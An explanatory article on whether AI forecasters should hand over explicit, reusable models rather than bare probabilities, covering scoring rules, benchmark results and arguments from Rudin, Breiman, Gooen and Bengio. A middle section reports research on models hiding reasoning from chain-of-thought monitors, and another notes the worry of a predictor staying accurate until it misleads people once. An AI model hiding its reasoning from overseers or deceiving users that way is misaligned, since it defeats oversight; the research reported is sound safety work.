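# Can AI forecasters produce reusable explicit models instead of bare predictions?

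## What a forecaster can hand over: a probability, a rationale or a model

An AI forecaster is a computer system that estimates how likely future events are. Most current ones combine a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) with a search engine and software that guides the model through its research. A user might ask whether a company will go public before March and get back a probability, often with a few paragraphs of reasons. By late 2026 the best of these systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters on the kinds of questions researchers usually test.

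A user might also want a model, meaning a formula or program that turns data into the forecast. Other people can read it, run it again next month with new numbers, or apply it to another country. Weather services have used such models of the atmosphere for decades. A language model that answers "70%" has usually not produced one. Researchers disagree about whether it should have to, and it isn't clear that it could without becoming less accurate.

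### Six answers to one question

Suppose a health department asks whether weekly flu admissions to hospitals in its state will exceed 1,000 four weeks from now. Those hospitals admitted 710 flu patients last week and 780 this week.

The barest answer is a probability, 0.70. A forecast in this form, a number without the procedure that produced it, is a *verdict*.

A forecaster can add reasons in prose. Metaculus, a website where people and bots compete at forecasting, has its own bots write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes before they state a probability. For the hospital question, the result might be a page about rising cases, a school holiday and a mild strain. The page is helpful, but a reader can't derive 0.70 from it, because the same reasons could just as well support 0.55.

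A list of weighed evidence is slightly more precise. In this example, rising admissions count strongly towards Yes and the mild strain counts weakly towards No. If the forecaster puts a number on each item, Bayes' rule can combine them. Without numbers, combining them still takes judgement.

A calculation shows the arithmetic behind the forecast. Admissions rose by about 10% this week, and four more weeks at that pace would take them from 780 to 780 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 1,142. If such four-week projections typically miss by about 25% in either direction (a standard deviation of 0.25 on the logarithmic scale), the chance that admissions end above 1,000 is 0.70.

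Replace the figures with names and the calculation becomes a program with adjustable inputs:

P(admissions > T) = Φ( (ln A + h · ln g − ln T) / s )

A is this week's admissions, g the weekly growth factor, h the number of weeks ahead, T the threshold and s the typical error. Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Anyone with the formula can lower the growth rate to 5% a week, which reduces the probability to 0.42, or put in another state's numbers.

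A reader can also see that the formula assumes constant growth, whereas real epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect. A general law can account for this slowdown. In the simplest standard model of an epidemic, the number of infected people I changes at the rate βSI/N − γI, where N is the population, S is the number of people still susceptible, β measures how readily the infection spreads and γ measures how quickly people recover. Growth slows as S falls, and the number of infected people starts to decline once S/N drops below γ/β. With different values of β and γ, the same equation can describe measles in one city and influenza in another. It also yields a peak, which the growth formula cannot. To forecast hospitalizations, it needs a further assumption about what share of infected people end up in hospital.

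### Explicit, auditable, reusable

An *explicit model* is a written equation, program or probabilistic model that turns stated inputs into a forecast and can be run without the AI that wrote it. A forecast is *auditable* if an outsider can trace how each input affects it and reproduce the result. A model is *reusable* if people can apply it to new questions, places or dates by changing only the inputs. Having one of these properties does not guarantee the others.

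| Output | Explicit? | Auditable? | Reusable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability alone | No | No | No |
| Prose reasons | No | The facts, but not the number | No |
| List of weighed evidence | Only with numbers and a rule for combining them | In part | Rarely |
| One-off calculation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Program with adjustable inputs | Yes | If short enough to read | Yes |
| General law | Yes | Yes | Yes, most widely |
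| Neural network's weights | No | No | Yes |

An epidemiologist could check the one-off calculation in a minute, but would have to start again for the next question. A neural network trained on ten years of admissions can turn a new state's data into a forecast at once, but its computation runs through millions of numerical weights that nobody can follow in practice, which makes it an *opaque model*. The weights are technically a program with inputs too, so the definition of "explicit" has to include being in a form that people can read. The boundary is less clear for long programs, because an AI can write ten thousand lines of code that a reviewer could trace in principle but won't in practice.

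A reusable model can also be inaccurate. Anyone can apply the growth formula to figures from any state in any week, but its forecast will be badly wrong in the week before the peak.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

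The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*: a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. If a forecaster puts the chance of an event at 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and reporting 0.5 also gives 0.25. The rule is *strictly* proper, as *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the term, because no other report has as good an expected score as the honest one.

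Small differences between Brier scores are hard to interpret, so the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the Brier Index in March 2026. It equals 100 × (1 − √mean Brier score), so perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. The institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In April 2026 the superforecasters had an index of 80.3 on one class of its questions, and the best AI system had 75.8. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* converts these back into Brier scores of roughly 0.039 and 0.059, so the AI system's Brier score was about 50% higher, although the two were only 4.5 index points apart.

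*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the events a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% should happen. To calculate calibration error, analysts commonly group similar forecasts, take the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps. A forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. In the Metaculus tournament of spring 2026, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes, so a bot that answered 33% every time would have been perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score would have been about 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time.

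Epidemic forecasters mostly predict quantities, and for these they use the *weighted interval score* (WIS). The hospital formula above has a median of about 1,140 admissions and an 80% interval from 830 to 1,570. For an interval from l to u that ought to miss the outcome with probability α, the interval score is its width, u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. With K intervals, a median m and an outcome y,

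WIS = [ ½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (interval score)ₖ ] / (K + ½)

If 1,040 patients arrive, the single interval is penalized only for its width of 740, the median is off by 100, and the WIS is about 83. If 1,670 arrive, 100 above the interval, the WIS is about 293. The WIS is measured in admissions, and lower is again better. Narrowing the interval reduces the width penalty every week but risks a large penalty in weeks when the outcome falls outside it.

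All these scores depend only on the forecast and the outcome, so an explicit model and an opaque one that give the same probabilities get the same score.

### How a language-model forecaster works

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that keeps a written record as it works. Each run starts from a probability of 0.5 and lasts at most ten steps. At each step, the language model chooses whether to search the web, open a page, fetch a data series or submit its answer. It also writes out its current "belief state", which consists of a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The system then averages the probabilities from five separate runs.

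The system's belief state is very close to the list of weighed evidence described above. Murphy ran the same agent with and without it on 400 past questions. Keeping the belief state raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, but brought no gain with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The language model writes a new probability after reading the latest search results, without a formula that connects the evidence to the number. Different runs can therefore end up far apart, and an outsider who tried to reproduce a single run might get quite a different answer. On one question that Murphy traces in detail, five runs had a standard deviation of 0.20.

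Simpler designs also do respectably. Metaculus's in-house bots search the news, answer a prompt of about 30 lines five times, and submit a combination of the five answers. More elaborate designs can also run calculations. For example, the agent that Ye and colleagues trained can write and run Python code to work out how often similar events have happened or to simulate what might come next. That code could contain an explicit model. But the training reward depends on the accuracy of the final probabilities and on correct formatting, so it doesn't encourage the agent to write code that would work for a second question.

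Ye and colleagues also split a forecaster's shortfall into two parts. The information gap is the difference between what all the evidence available at the time would support and what the agent's own findings support. The reporting gap is the difference between what those findings support and the probability the agent gives. Either gap can lead to a bad forecast, and a user who receives only the probability can't tell which one did.

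Benchmarks do little to encourage forecasters to produce explicit models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, a benchmark built from live prediction-market questions. The benchmark collects a probability and a short rationale from each language model but scores only the probability.

### How accurate they are in late 2026

In October 2025 the best language model on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, which projected parity for late 2026. In July 2026, slightly ahead of that projection, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.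 Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which ForecastBench takes from prediction platforms. These questions often call for judgement about one-off events. The other half of the benchmark comes from data series such as share prices, where a machine that can look up a lot of history has an obvious advantage.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The institute adjusts statistically for the difficulty of newer questions, but it concedes that this adjustment grows less reliable with time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that AI systems which keep improving are being compared with a fixed baseline. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work.

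Metaculus avoids the problem by giving bots and humans the same questions in the same season. Its head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question that resolves Yes is 100 × ln(bots' probability / humans' probability). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, that gap is equivalent to the bots putting 69.8% on the correct answer when the humans put 70%. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points, equivalent to about 57% against 70%.

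The best individual humans may still be ahead, since four of the ten professionals outscored every bot in the summer round. The result also holds only for the top bots, as a team of all 274 entrants lost to the professionals by 12 points.

There is less evidence that AI forecasters can beat crowds. Murphy compared the spring 2026 versions of four AI systems with a baseline that used no language model, only market prices for the market questions and historical frequencies for the rest. Only Murphy's own system beat the baseline significantly overall, with a Brier Index 3.4 points higher, and its clear gains were on the data-series questions. Its 2.3-point lead on market questions could have been chance. Some models add little to the crowd's forecast. Good Judgment reports that when ForecastBench put market prices in the prompt, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

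Nearly all of this concerns questions of the form "will X happen by this date?" A health department is at least as likely to want to know what would happen to hospital admissions *if* it closed schools. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), which took stock of the field in November, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions like that one and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected this ability to improve gradually as models get smarter. They wouldn't guess whether AI systems were now better or worse at it than the average smart person, but thought they were still worse than top superforecasters. Results from a new benchmarking experiment were a few months away. Users can already get probabilities for such questions from commercial AI forecasters, but for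 now they can mostly only guess how much to trust them.

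## The case for requiring explicit models

A user who can only guess how much to trust a probability might reasonably ask to see the working. Some researchers go further and argue that forecasters should have to supply it, in a form that other people can run. They come from different fields, including criminal justice, forecasting tournaments and AI safety, and few of them would defend every step below. Put together, though, their argument runs roughly like this:

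1. People who act on a forecast often know things that the forecaster doesn't, and they can only combine the two if they know what went into the forecast.
2. An explanation produced separately from the calculation may describe it wrongly.
3. A model that people can read is often as accurate as one that they can't.
4. People can correct, combine and reuse models, but they mostly have to start afresh from a number or a page of prose.
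5. A good record on ordinary questions can't show that a forecaster will be accurate, or honest, in the rare cases where an error would be disastrous.

Anyone who accepts all this should want the model even from a forecaster with an excellent Brier score.

### Rudin's objection to explaining opaque models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wrote the best-known attack on explanations added after the fact. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) objects to the common practice of training an opaque model and then fitting a simpler model to its outputs to explain it. The simpler model can't have perfect *fidelity*, meaning that it can't reproduce the original exactly, because if it did, nobody would need the original. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell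 which cases those are.

An explanation can also reproduce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal record are both correlated with race in these data, so a formula that uses race can approximate one that uses only age and criminal record. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't depend on race beyond those correlations.

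Judges also know things that the score leaves out. COMPAS takes no account of how serious the current charge is, so judges have to adjust for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't realize it. With a short enough model, they could see the omission. One that an algorithm derived from data predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It gives a point each for at least two earlier arrests, at least five, any arrest under a local ordinance, and release between the ages of 18 and 24. It takes a point off for release at 40 or older. The probability is then

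P(arrest) = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

A 22-year-old with three earlier arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores 2, which gives a forecast of 73%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, which gives 27%. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information to make a similar forecast. If clerks mistype 1% of those items, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

Rudin argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offenses had about the same error rates as COMPAS. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting mistakes in the data. Her general explanation is that many different models often fit a finite dataset about equally well. She calls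 these models the *Rashomon set*. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a model that people can read, though finding that model can take a lot of computation and expertise.

This argument applies to only part of what AI forecasters do. Rudin makes the claim mainly for structured data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. No such table exists for predicting whether a company will go public before March, and explicit models may lose more accuracy on questions like that. COMPAS is also an odd example of an opaque model, since, according to Rudin, it would be readable if its owner published it.

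She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organizations to report how accurate interpretable methods were. Both versions are fairly modest, since neither would require anyone to accept a less accurate forecast.

### Can written reasoning stand in for a model?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This does not resolve Rudin's objection, because the number a model gives need not follow from its stated reasons, even though the same system produces both. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring these chains for signs that an AI intends to misbehave, but warned that the ability to do so might be fragile.

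OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. It examined how well models can solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models get better at unwritten reasoning as their basic ability to predict text improves. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies.

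The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before their release, reached a similar conclusion in December. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

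These tests weren't about forecasting, and the institute has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use. But they show that a model can answer a hard question using steps that appear nowhere in its text. So a reader can't assume that a page of reasons describes how a model arrived at a forecast of 0.70.

An explicit model solves this problem for the calculation, because anyone who runs it gets the number from the stated inputs. The problem remains for the AI's choice of inputs. If a language model writes a program that sets weekly growth at 10%, its reason for choosing 10% may be as obscure as before, but everyone can see the figure and change it.

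### Prose reasons don't accumulate

Even when forecasters' reasons are sound, other people may not be able to build on them. In *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, a 2024 essay, a co-founder of the forecasting company FutureSearch complains that most of what forecasters learn goes to waste. Tournaments often have 30 to 50 questions, so the best strategy is to get each answer roughly right and move on. The co-founder once spent half a day on a single US Supreme Court case, building small models of how justices' ideology, the wider consequences of a ruling and the lower court's decision affect the outcome. The forecast seemed to improve with every hour. Parts of those models would have been useful for the next case, but tournaments reward only the probability.

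Prose also makes disagreements hard to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI causing an existential catastrophe and superforecasters who weren't. After long discussions, the skeptics' probability of such a catastrophe had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. According to the essay, the two sides would probably have converged more if they had used an existing model, such as Joe Carlsmith's, which multiplies the probabilities of six conditions for a catastrophe. With such a model, people who disagree about the overall probability can look for the condition that causes their disagreement.

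That is a guess, and the author has a commercial interest in it because FutureSearch builds a system that produces such models. One commenter replied that rationales are costly and that people get plenty of use from weather forecasts without understanding the details.

### Scorable functions

Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, proposed in 2024 that tournaments collect forecasters' models. Forecasters would answer a question by submitting code, which he calls a *scorable function*. The organizers would specify its inputs and outputs, and a platform would run it and score its answers as they resolve.

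Suppose the question asks for the probability that a given country's economy will shrink in a given year from 2027 to 2036. A forecaster could submit

p(country, year) = b + (c − b) × 0.5^(year − 2027)

where b is the share of past years in which that country's economy shrank and c is the forecaster's probability for 2027. The gap between the two halves every year, so forecasts for distant years drift back towards the historical average. The figures below are invented.

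| Country | b | c | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| India | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.045 |

The forecaster has made 1,900 forecasts for 190 countries with one line of code and two numbers per country. The organizers don't need to score them all. After the deadline, they could draw 40 countries at random, wait for the growth figures and average the Brier scores. If Italy's economy shrinks in 2027 and India's doesn't, those two forecasts score 0.36 and 0.0009. Forecasters don't know which countries will be drawn, so neglecting any of them could worsen their score. The 2027 results can't test the halving, which has no effect until 2028, so a function could do very well in its first year and still contain a bad assumption about all the later ones.

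A reader who is more pessimistic about Italy can raise c and see what changes. Another forecaster can use the function inside a larger model, such as one that predicts tax revenue. Gooen hoped people would build collections of small functions this way, for example by combining one for average salaries with one for remaining working years to get a third for lifetime earnings.

Gooen would accept anything from a single line to a neural network, so a function can be scorable without being auditable. Because the score depends only on the answers, tournament organizers who wanted readable models would have to require them or reward them separately.

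### What AI safety researchers want written down

Rudin and Gooen are mostly concerned with mistakes and wasted effort. Some AI safety researchers also worry that a very capable predictor might choose its answers for their effects on readers. A record of accurate predictions wouldn't rule this out, because a system that meant to mislead people on one important occasion would have good reason to be accurate until then.

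Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, suggested a way to benefit from such a system without acting on its outputs. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the idea in 2019 as *microscope AI*. Researchers train a network to predict some data, then examine its internal workings and write down what it has learned about the world in terms people understand. People use that knowledge to make their own decisions. For instance, if a network trained on hospital admissions turned out to track school terms, epidemiologists could add school terms to their equations. The approach depends on tools that can recover what a network has learned, including things no human knew before.

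Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, would have the AI write down its theories itself. His *Scientist AI*, which he and his co-authors proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), has two parts. A *world model* generates theories of cause and effect as statements in ordinary or formal language, and an *inference machine* uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. Each theory receives a weight according to how well it explains the data and how short it is:

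P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length in bits)

A theory that takes ten more bits to write down than its rival must make the data about 1,000 times more probable to get the same weight. The forecast is the weighted average of all the theories' predictions, so a danger predicted by only one plausible theory still affects the forecast.

Nobody can average over every possible theory, so the inference machine is a neural network that approximates the result. Bengio and his co-authors compare this to the game of Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing it well takes a large network. They accept that the machine's direct answers will generally remain uninterpretable. A user would still receive such an answer, but could ask the system about the causes and effects behind it. As of 2025, researchers had tested the methods for generating such theories only on short theories in narrow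 fields.

A newer version, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), adds an "Explainer" that proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The predictor can average over these statements to reach its probability and return them with the answer. Because the statements are used in the calculation, they should reflect it more accurately than reasons added afterwards, although a neural network still estimates how likely each statement is to be true.

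Bengio and Richardson's team also want the training data to distinguish "the minister said that admissions would peak in January" from "admissions will peak in January". The predictor would then treat the minister's remark as evidence to explain instead of something to repeat. The team lists requirements for converting the data this way but doesn't provide an algorithm.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) calls for a *world model* that describes how an AI's surroundings behave, a *safety specification* that defines acceptable outcomes, and a *verifier* that produces a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of violating the specification. The world model must be written down, but the AI itself can remain opaque.

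Suppose an AI assigns flu patients to hospitals, and the specification limits the chance of any intensive care unit running out of beds to 1%. The world model could be the epidemic equation with a range of values for β, plus rules for how long patients stay. The verifier would have to show that the AI's assignments keep the risk below 1% according to that model, with cautious assumptions wherever the model is uncertain. The world model should include every effect that bears on the specification, but it doesn't have to describe everything else. If it leaves out nurses catching flu, for example, hospitals could run short of staffed beds even though the proof is valid.

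## The case for accepting predictions from forecasters with good records

Experts in many fields have trusted clear, written models that turned out to be wrong, so some researchers conclude that people should judge forecasters by their results. They regard a long scored record as evidence of reliability, even if nobody can follow the forecaster's reasoning. They also argue that some subjects may have no description that is both short and accurate, and that a less accurate forecast can harm the people who rely on it.

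The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research supports the first claim. In the 1980s he noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going. He collected testable predictions from a wide range of experts and waited to see which came true. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than chance. Harford thinks that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly, and that scoring their predictions is a good way to test their justifications.

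### Breiman's two cultures

The statistician Leo Breiman made the classic case for judging models by their predictions. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he divided his profession into two cultures. The first, which he estimated included 98% of statisticians, assumes that the data came from a fairly simple process, such as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, and estimates the weights. The second treats the process as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts well on new data.

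Breiman objected that the first culture's conclusions describe the model, which may not resemble the world. One of his examples uses 19 facts about each of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a readable method that doctors know well, reduced this to 17.4%, and its weights suggested that variables 7 and 11 mattered most. But a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than predicting that everyone survives. A *random forest*, a large collection of partly random decision trees that vote on the answer, had an error rate of 12.3%. It pointed to variables 12 and 17, and a forest that used either one alone was wrong only 14.3% of the time, so a doctor who read the regression would have been misled about which variables mattered most.

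Rudin's Rashomon set comes from the same paper. With 30 possible inputs there are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and many of the resulting formulas may predict almost equally well even though they imply that different inputs matter. Rudin infers that at least one accurate model is probably readable, while Breiman infers that nobody should put much faith in any one model's explanation of the outcome. Both can be right, because a readable formula can predict well and still misrepresent what causes the outcome.

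They do disagree about accuracy. Breiman compared random forests with single decision trees, which people can read easily, on ten datasets. The forest cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognizing letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% in classifying breast tumors, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for diabetes. He concluded that simple models are generally not the most accurate. His comparison doesn't rule out that another readable model could match the forest.

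Some of his other examples are harder for Rudin's side. One system for reading handwritten digits averaged the answers of more than 1,000 trees and had an error rate of 0.7%, close to the limit of human ability. There may be no short formula for recognizing a handwritten 7. Questions about politics or business could be similar, because the decisive evidence might be a chief executive's recent remark, and a formula written in advance has no input for it.

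### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made a related argument about medicine in 2019. He said that doctors often can't explain their recommendations, though critics of opaque diagnostic systems say medical experts should be able to. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain.

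Plausible explanations have also hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed that this was false. Researchers also gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because those people were getting cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group.

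London therefore thinks a general preference for simpler models can be lethal. Suppose a readable test detects 90% of cases of a disease and an opaque one detects 93%. A hospital that chooses the readable test will miss 30 more cases in every 1,000. Some ethicists reply that patients benefit only if doctors use the result well, and that doctors may do better with a slightly less accurate test they understand.

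London wants regulators to limit each opaque system to the tasks on which researchers have tested it, and to require trials against current practice rather than rely on reputation. In one well-known case, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. They were, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The network could help find patients who do badly under standard care, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care would endanger people with asthma.

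AI forecasters rarely meet London's conditions. A drug trial gives one fixed treatment to many patients with the same illness, whereas a forecasting record combines questions about elections, share prices and epidemics. The forecaster also changes, and users then have to decide how much its old record still counts. Between January and July 2026, for example, Cassi AI refined how its system gathers and combines information, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

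### Why Gooen lost interest in stored models

Gooen proposed that tournaments collect scorable functions, but has since become much less enthusiastic about the idea. As language models improved, he came to expect that people would ask one for a forecast when they needed it, and that the AI could write a mathematical model on the spot. On this view, there is little point in making and maintaining models ahead of time, and people need to score the AI itself instead.

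Gooen would still store insights that are hard to find and useful for many questions. A note might list the two considerations people tend to miss when they estimate a company's revenue, and an obscure source that has good data. By the same standard, the epidemic equation is worth keeping, since it took work to discover and applies to many diseases. His argument is mainly against storing routine models that an AI can rewrite in a minute.

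If the AI writes a new model for each forecast, such as a different flu model every week, no single model builds up a track record. A good average score for the AI is then only indirect evidence that the current model is accurate.

A more practical objection came from a commenter on Gooen's original proposal, who doubted that most forecasters could write their views as functions at all. Most of them rely on intuition about the particular case. For example, someone might expect life expectancy to follow its 20-year trend until a cure for cancer arrives around 2030, adding three years in rich countries and, two years later, one and a half years in poor ones. The commenter thought that this sentence was a better description of the view than any code. A function could look like this:

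L(country, year) = trend(country, year) + c × J, once year ≥ 2030 + d

J is the jump (3 years or 1.5), d is the delay (0 or 2), and c is the chance that the cure arrives on schedule. The sentence did not include a value for c. If c is 1, the forecast for rich countries rises by three years, and if it is 0.1, the average forecast rises by only about four months. Gooen answered, roughly, that a sentence without probabilities can't be scored and that a language model could do the translation. He also thought that a simple trend with suitable uncertainty would give about 90% of the benefit. That seems plausible for life expectancy, but much less so for a question such as whether two governments will sign a treaty by June.

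### How many forecasts make a record?

If the AI is the thing to score, its record has to be long enough to separate skill from luck. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, work out how long for a benchmark that compares AI agents with prediction-market prices. The same calculation works for any two forecasters who answer the same questions. If they give probabilities b and p, and the outcome x is 1 or 0, the difference between their Brier scores on one question is

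(b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² − 2(b − p)x

Only the last term depends on the outcome. If the event's true chance is q, the difference has a standard deviation of 2 |b − p| √(q(1 − q)). Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that q is 0.5 and that the forecasters typically disagree by 15 percentage points. The standard deviation is then 0.15 (a variance of 0.0225), so on a single question luck is about 15 times as large as a true edge of 0.01. To have an 80% chance of detecting that edge, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test, they need

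n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 1,392 forecasts

If the forecasters typically disagree by only 10 points, about 620 are enough. Halving the edge quadruples the number needed. Every row of the table uses the 15-point assumption. The first and last rows use ForecastBench averages that Harford reports, converted approximately into Brier scores.

| Comparison | Brier difference | Forecasts needed |
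|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and ordinary people | 0.042 | About 80 |
| Superforecasters and the best language model, October 2025 | 0.02 | About 350 |
| A small but useful edge | 0.01 | About 1,400 |
| Superforecasters and the best AI system, autumn 2026 | 0.0006 | About 360,000 |

A record of ordinary length can therefore show that a forecaster is much better than the public, but it can't rank the leading systems. Collecting 1,392 forecasts would take about seven years at 50 questions per tournament and four tournaments a year. Metaculus' *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* describes a simulation in which one forecaster knew every true probability. Even a fairly large gap in skill was statistically significant less than half the time after 100 questions. Real tournaments give similar results. Wilson reports that professionals beat the best bots by 8.9 points per question in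 late 2024, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 70% rather than 64%, but doesn't list that season among the professionals' significant wins.

"Statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters" is also a weaker claim than "equally good". The Forecasting Research Institute calculated a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems. These tests failed to find a difference, but they would usually fail to detect a small one. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a respondent who pointed out that, with several systems tested every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance.

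An AI system can build a record much faster than a person. ForecastBench can score 225 of a new system's forecasts on data series within about ten days. But related forecasts tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. Suppose two forecasters predict flu admissions in all 50 US states every week, and their score differences in any two states have a correlation of 0.2. Each week then provides less evidence than five independent questions would. Detecting an average score difference of 0.01 would take about 300 weeks, even if the weeks were independent.

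### Where the record runs out

Disasters are too rare for forecasters' records to show whose predictions are better. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a dam failing at 1% and another at 0.1%. The chance of a century without a failure is 37% if the first is right and 90% if the second is, so such a century favors the lower figure by only about 2.5 to 1. If the first is right, it would take about 3,000 yearly forecasts to show that with Brier scores. An explicit model helps here because engineers can test its assumptions about flood heights and spillways separately, without waiting for a dam to fail.

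Long horizons and unfamiliar subjects cause similar problems. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about risks to humanity over the coming decades. By mid-2025 only 38 near-term questions were ready for analysis. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. On AI, the superforecasters did worse than the experts. They had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models later achieved on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, while the experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

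Three related questions are thin evidence, but the pattern seems to have continued. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI has since solved one. Some experts he consulted don't think there is a special problem with forecasting AI.

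Even a thorough test of a forecaster may be easier than it appears. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn of *temporal leakage*, in which information from after the forecast date gets into the test. For example, a model tested on questions about last year might have seen the outcomes during training. They also doubt that good test results carry over reliably to real-world forecasting.

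Some forecasts can never be scored. If a health department closes schools, nobody can observe how many people would have gone to hospital if the schools had stayed open. To get around this, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, so they can measure the decision's effect directly. Alexander thinks the game may show how much less accurate AI is at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones, although the real world is harder to predict.

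### Keeping the prediction and adding a model

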